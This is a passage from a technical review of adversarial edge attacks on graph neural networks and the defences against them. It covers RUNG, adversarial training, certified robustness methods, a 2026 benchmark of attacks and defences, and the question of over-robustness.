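A gradient attack may miss such combinations, because a link that RUNG cuts off has a gradient of zero. Mujkanovic and colleagues changed their attack on GNNGuard to get around a similar cutoff. Hou and colleagues mostly followed that team's general procedure but don't describe a special step for RUNG's cutoff, so a stronger attack may exist.

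Hou and colleagues also planned attacks on each of the other networks in the comparison and transferred them to RUNG. However, all of these were weaker against RUNG than the adaptive attack. At a budget of 40% on Cora ML, a transfer attack left RUNG's accuracy at 77.9%, almost 13 points higher than the adaptive attack did.

#### When most neighbours are false

MCP's breakdown point can't exceed 1/2. In Hou and colleagues' simulation, the MCP estimate moved to the centre of the outliers once they outnumbered the genuine points.

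RUNG nevertheless survived targeted attacks in which false links were the majority. With a budget of 200%, an attacker can add six links to a paper that has three, so two-thirds of its links are false. RUNG can still classify the paper because it cuts off most of the false links and can still use the paper's own words. Its use of those words also explains why its accuracy levelled off near the MLP's. At this budget, the genuine links no longer improve on the words alone.

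False majorities are less common in global attacks than one would expect from the budgets. Hou and colleagues tried budgets of 50% and 60% and described them as changing more than half of the edges. But they found that attackers almost always add links, and adding 60% more links makes only 37.5% of all links false. With the best settings, RUNG was more than 70% accurate at these budgets, better than the MLP. This is evidence that RUNG can extract useful information from a badly damaged graph, although the operator would have to know which settings to use.

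#### Choosing the cutoff

A smaller γ deletes more links, which makes RUNG more robust but less accurate on a clean graph. For budgets up to 10%, a large γ worked best, and the network behaved much like an ℓ1 network. For budgets of 20% or more, a γ of around 0.5 worked best. Hou and colleagues used γ = 3 for all budgets in their main tests, because an operator doesn't normally know how many links an attacker will change.

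They also chose the settings that gave RUNG the best robustness while reducing clean accuracy by less than one point. For the other defences, they mostly kept the settings from the original papers. This may have given RUNG some advantage, but it can't explain the large gap between RUNG and its own ℓ1 version.

#### Attackers who add their own papers

RUNG did less well when the attacker could add new nodes. Hou and colleagues tested this on Citeseer by adding 100 papers with up to 200 links each, and RUNG's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 51.1%. It was still the most accurate of the networks they compared, ahead of Soft Median at 38.9% and the GCN at 28.1%.

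But it was far below the 67.7% that the MLP achieved in the other global tests on Citeseer. An attacker who adds papers can also choose their words, so they don't have to search the graph for neighbours similar enough to get past the cutoff. RUNG's advantage in the earlier tests depends partly on the attacker having to use existing papers.

### Later tests and related methods

Later studies have not established how well RUNG would withstand a stronger adaptive attack. It was the best defence on heterophilous graphs in a 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, but their gray-box tests did not include attacks designed to defeat a particular defence.

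*Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses adaptive attacks to test its defence, GPR-GAE, which cleans the graph before a separate classifier uses it. The robust networks the paper compares with GPR-GAE are EvenNet and a version of Soft Median, so the comparison doesn't show whether GPR-GAE would outperform RUNG.

A newer alternative to the mean is less promising against extreme neighbours. *Graph Representation Learning via Adaptive Expectile Aggregation* (2026) presents ExpectileGCN, which replaces the mean with an expectile, a mean that weights values above and below it differently. At a level of 0.1, for example, a value above the expectile gets one-ninth the weight of a value below it. The network learns the best level during training, and the paper proves that this can reduce classification errors compared with the mean.

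The pull still grows with distance on both sides, though, so an attacker can move an expectile any distance with a single false neighbour that is extreme enough. ExpectileGCN also uses the same level for every neighbourhood, so an attacker who knew that level could choose false neighbours on the side with the greater weight.

Researchers have also used RUNG's penalty outside graphs. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, uses a weighted average, called attention, to combine information from different words. *ProTransformer* (2024) treats attention as a smoothing problem and replaces its squared penalty with ℓ1, MCP, the Huber penalty, or a combination of Huber and MCP. The Huber penalty is squared for small differences and grows like ℓ1 for large ones. *Robustness Reprogramming for Representation Learning* (2024) applies a similar reweighting method to how a network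 matches its input against learned patterns.

For citation networks, better features might help RUNG more than another penalty would. RUNG can cut off a false link only if the MLP gives the two papers clearly different representations, and the standard datasets describe papers with little more than word lists. *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2025) found that GNNGuard, which also relies on similarity, did surprisingly well with modern text encoders, which turn a paper's full text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The same study found that models that resisted changes to the links tended to be vulnerable to changes in the text, and vice versa. An attacker who could edit a paper's text as well as its links could corrupt the starting representation that RUNG relies on.

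## Adversarial training and robustness certificates

Hou and colleagues could test RUNG only against existing attacks, so a stronger one might still defeat it. Two other approaches address the worst case. Adversarial training trains a network on the most damaging graph an attack can find within the budget. A robustness certificate is a proof that no attack within the budget can change a given prediction.

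### Training on attacked graphs

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of [ max over A′ of Σᵢ ℓ(f(θ, A′)ᵢ, yᵢ) ],

where A′ may differ from the real graph by at most Δ edges. The sum adds up the loss ℓ between the prediction f for each labelled paper i and its true topic yᵢ. Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 0.2 on the clean graph and 1.5 on the worst attacked graph, while another has losses of 0.4 and 0.7. Ordinary training would select the first set and adversarial training the second.

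Adversarial training is a defence against evasion because the attacker in this formula alters the graph after the weights are set, whereas Metattack alters it before the network trains.

Nobody can search every graph within a realistic budget, so Xu and colleagues, who first trained GCNs this way, approximated the worst one with their PGD attack. They trained for 1,000 rounds, compared with 200 for an ordinary GCN, and each round ran 20 PGD steps on the graph before updating the weights. The table shows error rates on Cora in percent.

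| Edges changed in the attack | Ordinary training | Trained at 5% | Trained at 10% | Trained at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.1 | 18.2 | 19.0 | 21.3 |
| 5% | 27.9 | 22.0 | 23.9 | 26.5 |
| 10% | 32.7 | 32.1 | 26.4 | 31.0 |
| 20% | 40.2 | 40.1 | 36.3 | 33.5 |

Adversarial training at 5% prevented more than half of the additional errors caused by a 5% attack, but it barely helped against a 10% attack. Training at 20% helped against larger attacks but raised the error rate on the clean graph by three percentage points. Xu and colleagues recommend training at 10%.

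### When the test papers are visible

Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, found that most of these gains came from the test setup. The training graph already contained the test papers and their genuine links, and only the attacker changed anything afterwards. A defender could therefore store the clean graph and use it in place of any later graph. This would give perfect robustness with no loss of accuracy, and Gosch and colleagues proved that it solves the min-max problem. But it would be useless in practice, where new papers arrive and the network has to use their links.

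Real networks came close to this trick through self-training. A first network trains on the clean graph and predicts a topic for every unlabelled paper, including the test papers. A second network then trains on the true labels and these predictions, so its training data include a prediction, unaffected by any attack, for each test paper.

Self-training alone accounted for most of the robustness on Cora. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and using it without self-training sometimes made the GCN less robust. A more flexible network, trained against attacks on up to 100% of the edges, had memorised which words went with which predicted topic and kept almost the same accuracy under severe attack.

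Gosch and colleagues therefore removed the validation and test papers from the training graph and added them back only for evaluation. They recommend this setup for all research on evasion.

### Learnable diffusion and limits for each paper

Adversarial training can only choose among the networks that a design allows, and a GCN always averages its neighbours in the same way. Gosch and colleagues mainly used GPRGNN, which first runs an MLP on each paper's words and then computes

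softmax( Σₖ γₖ Âᵏ H ), with k from 0 to 10.

H holds the MLP's class scores, and ÂᵏH is their average after k rounds of aggregation. The network learns the weights γ, so this design is called learnable diffusion. Suppose the MLP favours a paper's true topic by 1, but false links have pushed the one-round average to −1.5 and the two-round average to 0.2. A network that uses only the one-round average gets the topic wrong. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the total is 0.6 − 0.3 + 0.04 = 0.34, which is positive, so the prediction is right.

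This flexibility creates a new problem, because the safest response to a very strong attacker is to set every weight except γ₀ to zero and ignore the links. Earlier adversarial training limited only the total number of changes. On Cora ML, 5% of the edges is about 400 links (the study's figure of 798 seems to count each link twice), roughly 70 times as many as the average paper in the dataset has. An attacker with that budget can completely replace many papers' neighbourhoods, perhaps so that their original labels no longer fit. In a small test on a karate club's social network, GPRGNN learned to ignore almost all the links when trained against such an attacker.

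Gosch and colleagues added a limit for each paper, usually half its number of links, rounded down. Their attack, LR-BCD, works like PR-BCD but goes through the candidate links from strongest to weakest and accepts each one only if it stays within the total limit and the limits for both papers. With these limits, GPRGNN still used the links in the karate club network.

The next table shows accuracy on Citeseer. The attacks are adaptive, and the budget is a share of the test papers' links.

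| Network | Training attack | No attack | 10%, LR-BCD | 10%, PR-BCD | 25%, LR-BCD | 25%, PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | None | 72.0 | 54.7 | 51.7 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| GCN | LR-BCD | 71.8 | 62.5 | 57.6 | 56.2 | 46.1 |
| Soft Median | None | 72.9 | 64.2 | 61.0 | 61.5 | 52.6 |
| GPRGNN | None | 74.2 | 58.9 | 55.3 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| GPRGNN | LR-BCD | 73.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 70.1 | 60.9 |
| GPRGNN | PR-BCD | 72.6 | 69.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 | 64.3 |

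Adversarial training improved GPRGNN far more than it improved the GCN, so the design matters as much as the training. GPRGNN lost only 3.6 points under the 25% LR-BCD attack, compared with 26.7 for an ordinary GCN. Similarly, on Cora ML, GPRGNN's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 74.4% and the GCN's from 82.5% to 48.5%. On Squirrel, a heterophilous network, the adversarially trained GPRGNN was less accurate than the GCN without an attack (37.8% compared with 42.0%) but much more accurate under attack (33.8% compared with 15.8%).

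However, LR-BCD is a mild attack. A paper with one link has a limit of zero, so the attack can't give it a false link or use it as a false neighbour, even though attackers prefer obscure papers. The PR-BCD columns report a harder test. The Citeseer comparison also has no MLP, so it doesn't show how much of GPRGNN's accuracy still depends on the links. Training against PR-BCD produced weights like those GPRGNN learns when a graph is uninformative.

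LR-BCD makes adversarial training practical on larger graphs. On the citation network of 169,000 papers, training took about 10 seconds per pass and used less than 20 GB of memory, whereas the method of Xu and colleagues would need several terabytes. The trained network could withstand about twice as many changed edges as an ordinary GPRGNN before its accuracy fell below an MLP's.

Some newer methods no longer search for the worst graph within a fixed edge budget. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) perturbs the hidden representations in every layer, which doesn't correspond to changing any particular number of links. *AdvSynGNN* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to propose changes to the graph. That network gives each pair of nodes a probability of being flipped, so a probability of 0.2 weakens an existing link to 0.8 or creates a new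 one with weight 0.2. A third network penalises altered graphs that look unrealistic.

### An exact certificate for PageRank networks

Adversarial training offers no guarantee, since a better attack might find a graph that training missed. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, gave the first certificate for edge changes. It applies to networks that run an MLP on each paper and then average the scores by personalised PageRank. Imagine a random walker who starts at the target paper. At each step the walker follows a random link with probability α and otherwise jumps back to the target. The PageRank π(u) is the share of time the walker spends at paper u, and the target's margin over a rival topic is

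Σᵤ π(u) · m(u),

where m(u) is the MLP's score for the target's topic at paper u minus its score for the rival.

Suppose m is 1 for the target and for both of its neighbours, and the neighbours link only to themselves. The walker then spends 1 − α of the time at the target and divides the rest equally between the neighbours, so the margin is 1. The attacker may add one link to the target, and the lowest value of m in the graph is −3. With α = 0.5, the worst possible margin is

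0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 1 − 3)/3 ≈ 0.33.

The margin is still positive, so no permitted attack can change the prediction to the rival topic. With α = 0.85, the margin would be −0.13 and the attack would succeed. Bojchevski and Günnemann likewise found that lowering α made many more papers certifiable and reduced accuracy by at most half a point.

In a real graph, the attacker can change links at many papers, and the number of possible graphs grows exponentially. But the margin is a weighted sum of the values that the walker encounters, so finding the worst graph is a standard problem of choosing the best action at every location. The algorithm has four steps:

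1. Start from any permitted set of changes.
2. Calculate the long-run value of a walk from each paper.
3. At each paper, select the changes that lower the margin most, up to that paper's own limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the selection stays the same.

When the only limits are per paper, this method finds the exact worst-case graph. For each ordered pair of topics, the same graph is worst for every target, so Cora ML's seven topics need at most 49 runs. A prediction is proven safe if its worst-case margin is positive against every rival topic, and if any margin is negative, the graph that produces it is a working attack. The calculation took seconds with 10,000 links open to change.

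Limiting the total number of changes makes the problem NP-hard, so Bojchevski and Günnemann calculate a lower bound on the margin instead. A positive bound still proves that the prediction is robust, but a negative one may only mean that the bound is too loose. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) extends the certificate to limits that weight added and deleted links differently.

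Adding the worst-case margin to the training loss raised the share of certified papers by about 13% against an attacker who could only delete links, and accuracy on Citeseer improved slightly.

The PageRank certificate doesn't cover an ordinary GCN, because the ReLU between aggregation steps makes the margin nonlinear. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) handles ReLU by giving each possible edge change a yes-or-no variable and using a constraint solver to check whether any permitted combination changes the predicted class. The paper's verifier, GNNev, supports sum, mean and max aggregation, and both added and deleted edges. But it may need up to N² such variables, where N is the number of nodes close enough to affect the target. For a target with 50 nodes in range, that is 2,500 variables, so verifying against added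 edges is practical only if the list of candidate edges is fairly short.

### Voting over random copies

Randomised smoothing works with any network because it uses only the network's predictions. In *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) make many randomly altered copies of the graph, deleting each existing link with one probability and adding each absent link with a much smaller one. The network classifies the target in every copy, and the most common class becomes the prediction.

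Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for deletion and 0.01 for addition, and topic A wins 95% of the votes on the clean graph. An attacker adds one false link.

- In copies of the clean graph, that link is absent 99% of the time. In copies of the attacked graph, it is absent 60% of the time, because the random process deletes it.
- When the link is absent, the two sets of copies are statistically identical, so A gets the same share of the votes in both.
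- In the worst case, A gets no votes at all when the link is present. All its votes then come from copies without the link, where its share is 0.95/0.99 ≈ 96%.
- On the attacked graph, A therefore gets at least 0.6 × 96% ≈ 57.6% of the votes.

That is a majority, so no single added link anywhere in the graph can change the prediction. If A had started with 80% of the votes, the guarantee would be only 48.5%, and there would be no certificate.

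The same reasoning gives the share of votes that A needs on the clean graph for larger budgets:

| Links changed | If the attacker adds them | If the attacker deletes them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% | 69.7% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 81.6% |
| 3 | 99.0% | 88.9% |
| 5 | 99.95% | 95.9% |

Additions are much harder to certify here because the random process rarely adds a given link, so the clean copies provide little evidence of how the network would respond to it. Adding links more often would help, but the random links would soon outnumber the genuine ones. Bojchevski and colleagues calculate that a probability of 0.01 gives each paper in Cora ML about 28 random links, compared with an average of six genuine ones.

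The vote shares are estimated from a finite number of copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which was 1% in the tests. With a million copies, certifying every test paper in Cora ML took just under 25 minutes. None of the three networks tested was very robust to edge changes.

Gosch and colleagues used this method to check their adversarially trained networks. Certified accuracy is the share of papers whose prediction is both correct and guaranteed. On Citeseer, with the probabilities from the example, it was as follows:

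| Network | Training attack | No changes | 3 added links | 5 deleted links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | None | 38.3% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Soft Median | None | 63.5% | 62.0% | 62.3% |
| GPRGNN | None | 56.2% | 44.1% | 46.1% |
| GPRGNN | LR-BCD | 72.3% | 69.1% | 69.8% |
| GPRGNN | PR-BCD | 71.2% | 70.7% | 70.7% |

The GCN's accuracy was 72.0% before smoothing, and the random copies removed nearly half of it. GPRGNN lost 18 points without adversarial training, while the two adversarially trained versions lost only 1.4 points each. These small losses aren't entirely good news, because they probably mean that the networks rely on the papers' words. Citeseer is about as large as Cora ML, so each random copy must contain far more random links than genuine ones, yet the networks' votes remain almost unanimous. An MLP uses only the words, so its predictions are certified against any number of edge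 changes.

### Certifying 200 edges

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) appears to have the largest certified edge budget for node classification, at 200 edges. Li and Wang report a certified accuracy of about 70% at that budget. Their four main graphs have between 2,995 and 19,717 nodes, and 200 edges is 2.4% of the edges in Cora ML and 0.5% of those in PubMed.

AGNNCert also uses votes, but it needs no random sampling, so its guarantee is certain. A hash function, which assigns each link to a group by a fixed rule, divides the links among T smaller graphs. Each of these keeps all the papers and their words. The network classifies the target in every one, and the majority wins. An added or deleted link affects only one of the smaller graphs and can therefore change only one vote. Ignoring ties, the certified budget is

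(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up)/2, rounded down.

For example, if the vote is 25 to 6, nine changes could at worst make it 16 to 15, so the prediction is certified against nine changes.

By this formula, a budget of 200 requires at least 400 votes. Li and Wang's default for node classification is T = 30, which could certify at most 15 changes, so the headline result must use a much larger T. A paper in Cora ML has 5.6 links on average, so with 400 smaller graphs, a typical paper has no links in about 394 of them, and its prediction there depends only on its own words. Those 394 votes are identical, so they certify nearly 200 changes by themselves. At this budget, the certificate is little more than the guarantee that an MLP already provides. The method isn't clearly more accurate than an MLP either, since MLPs scored 65.0% and 77.1% in other experiments on Cora ML.

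The large budget is therefore a poor measure of how safely a network can use links. Li and Wang ran a more informative test on a network of 2.4 million Amazon products, measuring accuracy and running time with 80 smaller graphs. A typical product has about 50 links, so nearly half of the smaller graphs contain at least one of its links. Accuracy stayed close to that of the undefended network, but 80 votes can certify at most 40 changes in a graph with more than 60 million links.

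Voting reduced accuracy only slightly on the smaller graphs. With a GCN as the voter, accuracy fell from 73% to 70% on Cora ML and from 86% to 81% on PubMed. Computing time increased much more, from 0.01 to 7.35 seconds for classifying Cora ML's test papers and from 0.03 to 17 seconds for each training pass.

A second version of AGNNCert treats each link as two one-way links and groups these by the paper they come from. A new paper can then influence other papers in only one of the smaller graphs, however many links it has. This version therefore certifies predictions against attackers who add their own papers, an attack that RUNG handled poorly.

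### Poisoning and changed features

All of these certificates hold only if the network's weights are fixed, so they cover only evasion attacks. A link added before training could change the weights and, through them, every vote. A certificate against poisoning therefore requires voters trained on separate parts of the graph. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) provides one, and its certified budget is again half the winner's lead.

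A smoothing certificate can still help when the graph may already contain false links. If it guarantees that deleting up to five links can't change a prediction, removing up to five false links wouldn't change it either. Bojchevski and colleagues certified predictions against many more deletions when their random copies of the graph only deleted links. But a certificate shows only that the false links don't determine the trained network's prediction, and they may already have damaged its weights during training.

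Guarantees for edges also don't carry over to features. When Bojchevski and colleagues certified robustness to changes in the papers' words, a graph attention network (which learns how much weight to give each neighbour) was more robust than a GCN or APPNP. For edge changes, APPNP was the most robust and the attention network fell behind. Abbahaddou (2025), in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, presents GCORN, a GCN whose weight matrices stay close to orthonormal so that small changes in the features can't grow from layer to layer. This limits the effect of altered words, but a false link adds a whole new neighbour. Certificates for edge changes also don't cover flipped training labels, which are another kind of poisoning attack.

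Certificates can cover the explanation for a prediction as well as the predicted class. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) also uses votes to guarantee that a limited number of edge changes can't replace too many of the links given as the explanation. A fraud investigator who relies on those links would need both guarantees, because an attack could leave the prediction unchanged but point the investigator to the wrong accounts.

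## A controlled comparison of attacks and defences in 2026

Certificates are rare, and most published defences come only with test results. These are hard to compare because nearly every study chose its own targets, data splits and network settings. Ngo and colleagues therefore put seven attacks and nine defences through the same tests on six graphs. (Their abstract counts eight defences, but their tables include nine.)

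### The protocol

The benchmark consists of 453,461 training runs, 78% of which were only for choosing settings. For each network, Ngo and colleagues tried many combinations of settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate (2,187 combinations for the GCN), and kept the one with the best accuracy on a validation set from the clean graph. They tuned the attackers' surrogates in the same way. Many earlier studies fixed these settings in advance, which can distort the results, because tuning the networks changed an attack's success rate by 5.2 percentage points on average and by up to 19.

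They split each of the smaller graphs at random five times and ran every test three times per split. In each run, they attacked 50 test nodes that the network had classified correctly on the clean graph:

- the ten with the most links
- the ten with the fewest links
- the ten with the largest classification margins
- the ten with the smallest margins
- ten random nodes.

The usual selection, which comes from the Nettack paper, considers margins but not the number of links.

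Attackers could change one to five edges per target. They planned each attack on a surrogate model, and Ngo and colleagues then tested the altered graph twice, once on the trained network (evasion) and once after retraining the network on it (poisoning). Six of the attacks come from earlier papers: Nettack, PGD, PR-BCD, SGA, GOttack and FGA, which changes the edge with the strongest gradient. The seventh is a simple baseline that Ngo and colleagues designed.

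### Results with one changed edge

With one changed edge, the six published attacks flipped 26% to 32% of the GCN's predictions on Cora under evasion, and 29% to 33% under poisoning. GNNGuard, which ignores links between nodes with dissimilar representations, reduced the evasion rates to between 7% and 8%. With five changed edges, every published attack flipped at least 59% of the GCN's predictions, but only 21% to 25% of GNNGuard's.

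The next table shows the percentage of targets flipped under evasion with one edge, averaged over all seven attacks. Squirrel and Chameleon are heterophilous networks of linked Wikipedia pages. GARNET rebuilds the graph from its strongest patterns, as GCN-SVD does, and then removes unimportant links. NoisyGNN changes how the network trains.

| Network | Cora | Citeseer | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
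| GCN, no defence | 26.7 | 25.4 | 38.9 | 36.9 |
| GNNGuard | 7.4 | 3.9 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| GRAND | 16.3 | 20.5 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| RUNG | 18.6 | 18.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| GARNET | 18.9 | 20.0 | 13.0 | 13.7 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 20.8 | 19.6 | – | – |
| GCORN | 22.3 | 19.5 | 18.1 | 15.3 |
| ElasticGNN | 22.5 | 21.3 | 15.6 | 13.0 |
| NoisyGNN | 23.7 | 27.0 | 57.4 | 45.9 |
| RGCN | 26.8 | 22.0 | 26.3 | 25.0 |

GNNGuard led by a large margin on the citation networks. Most of the other defences there scored within a few points of each other, and many individual results varied by more than that between runs. RGCN was no better than the undefended GCN on Cora, and NoisyGNN was much worse than the GCN on the Wikipedia networks.

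GNNGuard also trains much faster than RUNG. It took about 2 seconds on Cora and 4 on PubMed, while RUNG took 131 seconds on Cora and more than an hour on PubMed.

### Why so few predictions flipped

The attacks flipped at most about a third of the GCN's predictions on Cora, whereas the exhaustive search by Chen and colleagues found a harmful edge for about 80% of papers. The choice of targets explains only part of this difference. Papers with many links or large margins make up 20 of the benchmark's 50 targets but a far smaller share of the graph. Even if none of those 20 flipped, an 80% success rate on the other 30 would give 48% overall.

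Tuning doesn't explain the rest either, since Ngo and colleagues found that tuned networks were generally more vulnerable than untuned ones on Cora and Citeseer.

The main reason is probably that Chen and colleagues tried nearly 2,500 edges per paper on the trained network itself and counted a success if any of them worked, while the attacker in the benchmark gets one attempt and chooses the edge using a different network, the surrogate. A harmful edge may exist for most papers, but the attacker often fails to find it with the surrogate.

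Results for the citation network of 169,000 papers support this explanation. PR-BCD did much better than SGA on this graph when Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues let it attack the GCN directly. In the benchmark, both attacks used surrogates, and SGA did better. With one edge, SGA flipped 36.7% of the GCN's predictions and PR-BCD flipped 23.3%. With five edges, the figures were 58.7% and 39.3%. SGA and PR-BCD were the only published attacks that finished on this graph within the 120-hour limit.

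### Nodes with many links are harder to flip

Ngo and colleagues used the same budgets for all targets, whereas the Nettack study gave larger budgets to well-connected targets. In poisoning attacks on four undefended networks, the average misclassification rate for the targets with the most links ranged from only 0.05 to 0.28, depending on the attack. Including targets chosen by their number of links lowered the attacks' success rates by 9.8 points on average.

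They also broke down the success of Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD under evasion by the target's number of links:

| Links | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 8 | 50% | 26% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 15 | 18% | 1% |

The breakdown doesn't include the attack budget, but these rates are too high for one-edge attacks, which flipped about 30% of all targets, and better fit a budget of several edges. The decline is also uneven, as the rate on Cora rises again to 47% at 12 links, with a standard deviation of 41 points.

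This pattern is further evidence against a literal reading of the breakdown point, by which a well-connected paper would be the most fragile.

Ngo and colleagues suggest that defences should concentrate on nodes with few links. They also doubt that attacks developed on sparse citation networks would work as well on real networks, where nodes often have many more links. But an attacker who cares about one well-connected account can still use more edges to attack it, and a test with at most five edges can't show how many would be enough.

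### A simple baseline often beats published attacks

The baseline, L1D-RND, uses no surrogate and no gradients. For each change, it chooses at random between adding and deleting a link:

1. To add a link, it draws a random sample of nodes that the target isn't linked to and picks the one with the most links.
2. To delete a link, it draws a random sample of the target's original neighbours. It removes the one whose features, added to those of its own neighbours, have the largest total.

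Attacking 50 targets on Cora with one edge took 0.17 seconds, compared with about 20 seconds for Nettack and 111 for PGD.

The baseline was the weakest attack overall against undefended networks on the citation graphs. Its one-edge success rate against the GCN on Cora was 13.2%, compared with 29.6% for Nettack. But against defended networks, it had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. If all seven attacks were equally good, each would rank first in about six of every 45 settings by chance. The baseline was especially effective against GRAND, ranking first in 26 of 30 tests.

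Ngo and colleagues suggest two reasons. A well-connected false neighbour carries information from many other nodes into the target's neighbourhood, and defences may be tuned to the kinds of edges that optimised attacks add. The results for GARNET fit the second reason, since the baseline did better against it than every published attack except Nettack. GARNET resembles GCN-SVD, which is weak against false links to well-connected papers, while attacks planned on an ordinary GCN mostly add links to papers with few links.

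### Why GNNGuard does well here but fails against adaptive attacks

GNNGuard performed best on the citation networks, yet Mujkanovic and colleagues found that it offered little protection against attacks designed for it. The results are compatible because the benchmark's attackers choose their changes using an undefended surrogate model, so many of those changes involve links that GNNGuard ignores.

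The published attacks, which were planned on the undefended GCN, had little or no advantage against GNNGuard over the baseline, which involves hardly any planning. On Cora, the baseline flipped 6.3% of targets, almost as many as the published attacks. On PubMed, it flipped 6.5% and the published attacks only 2.5% to 4.3%, although they had been about three times as effective as the baseline against the undefended GCN.

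Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD directly on some defended networks and report only marginal differences from the version that used a surrogate. This isn't strong evidence that the defences would withstand adaptive attacks, because the benchmark includes no attacks built to defeat a particular defence. A general-purpose attack like PR-BCD makes no adjustment for GNNGuard's similarity cutoff.

An operator could therefore reasonably use GNNGuard against attackers who don't know it is there, but it would be a poor choice if its use were public or an attacker could discover it.

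### Heterophilous graphs and misleading zeros

GNNGuard had an error rate of zero on Chameleon because it deleted every link in the graph. Linked pages in Chameleon tend to be dissimilar, so a filter that keeps only links between similar pages removes genuine links along with false ones. The resulting classifier used only each page's own features, so no change to the links could affect it.

The success measure can't reveal this problem because it counts only targets that the network classified correctly before the attack. A network that gets most pages wrong can therefore still have a perfect score. A fair comparison on such graphs would also need the network's accuracy on the clean graph and an MLP's accuracy.

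GNNGuard's results on Squirrel are odd in a different way. Most of the attacks flipped 35.7% of targets under both evasion and poisoning, whether they changed one edge or five, so this figure is not a useful measure of robustness either.

RUNG, which cuts off links between very different nodes in each layer, kept the error rate under every one-edge evasion attack on the two Wikipedia networks to 2.7% or less. Poisoning was more effective, with error rates of 6% to 21%. Ngo and colleagues call RUNG the best defence for these graphs, but in an appendix they interpret the fall in its average evasion error rate, from 18.6% on citation networks to 1.5% here, as a sign that it becomes unstable. A lower error rate means fewer flipped predictions, so the fall shows greater stability, though RUNG may achieve much of this by cutting off most links and relying on the pages' own features.

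The ranking of the attacks also changed. Against the GCN on Squirrel, Nettack flipped 1.9% of targets with one edge, while FGA flipped 62.4%, PR-BCD 69.9% and GOttack, which favours peripheral nodes, 13.3%. Nettack also tends to choose nodes with few links, whereas earlier research found that links between well-connected nodes are effective on heterophilous graphs. The baseline, which favours well-connected nodes, flipped 64.5% with two edges. Its one-edge average of 24.9% is unreliable because the standard deviation was 33 points.

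### When the prediction ought to change

All these tests count a changed prediction as an error, which assumes that the target's true class stays the same. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues question that assumption in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023). Most nodes in real graphs have few links, so an attacker with even a small budget can replace a node's whole neighbourhood. The new links may then be better evidence for another class.

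To separate the two cases, they compare the network with a reference classifier that determines which class the graph now supports. Both must agree on the clean graph. There are then two ways for the network to go wrong:

| | Reference class | Network's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Stays the same | Changes |
| Over-robustness | Changes | Stays the same |

Over-robustness is thus a failure to respond to evidence that should have changed the prediction.

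Nobody has a perfect reference classifier for real graphs, so Gosch and colleagues generated synthetic graphs from the same kind of two-class model that Ma, Shah and colleagues used to study averaging. In this model, two nodes are linked with probability p if they belong to the same class and q if they don't. Because the researchers know these probabilities, they can calculate the most likely class of any new node from its features, its links and the other nodes' labels, and no classifier can be more accurate on average than one that always picks this class.

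If the two classes have the same number of nodes and links are rare, the calculation is approximately

log-odds of class A = w + (a − b) · log(p/q),

where w is the evidence from the node's features, and a and b are its numbers of links to nodes in classes A and B. Suppose w is 1, the node has two links to class A, and same-class links are nine times as likely as cross-class links, so that log(p/q) is about 2.2. An attacker now adds links to class B:

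| False links | Log-odds of class A | Most likely class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | A |
| 1 | 3.2 | A |
| 2 | 1.0 | A |
| 3 | −1.2 | B |

A network that switches to B after one or two false links has made an error, while one that still predicts A after three is over-robust. Nettack's usual budget for this node would be four changes, which is enough to cross the boundary.

Gosch and colleagues trained several graph neural networks on these synthetic graphs, then added new nodes and altered their links. They compared the number of changes needed to alter a node's reference class with the number needed to alter the network's prediction. For most nodes, commonly used budgets allowed many graphs in which the reference class had changed. Every network they tested was over-robust, and over-robustness made up a considerable part of what the usual tests would count as robustness. The networks also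 had adversarial examples, so they were too sensitive to some changes and not sensitive enough to others.

#### Using the neighbours' labels

Their remedy is label propagation, which brings the known labels into the prediction. It starts with a table Y that contains the true label of each labelled node and the network's predicted probabilities for the others. It then repeatedly computes

F′ = αÂF + (1 − α)Y,

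where F holds the current class scores, Â averages over neighbours (here without the link to the node itself), and α sets how much the neighbours count. A node that gains several neighbours with known labels in class B therefore moves towards class B. On the synthetic graphs, this significantly reduced over-robustness without lowering accuracy or making the networks easier to attack. Results on real graphs were similar.

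They also proved that accuracy and robustness don't conflict when the task is to classify one new node and the reference is the best possible classifier. That classifier is the most accurate by definition, and it has neither adversarial examples nor over-robustness because its predictions always match the reference.

An MLP shows why both kinds of error matter. Changes to the links never alter its predictions, so it has no adversarial examples, but it is over-robust whenever new links should change the answer. GNNGuard has the same problem on Chameleon once it has deleted all the links.

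#### Does a false link change the truth?

An important limitation of the synthetic test as a model of attacks is that the reference classifier treats every link, including the attacker's, as if the normal process had produced it. That is correct for a genuine new link, but a fraudster who follows a hundred honest users is still a fraudster, and a paper on genetic algorithms doesn't change its topic when somebody adds false citations. In these cases, a network that keeps its original prediction is right about the true class, even if the altered graph favours another one.

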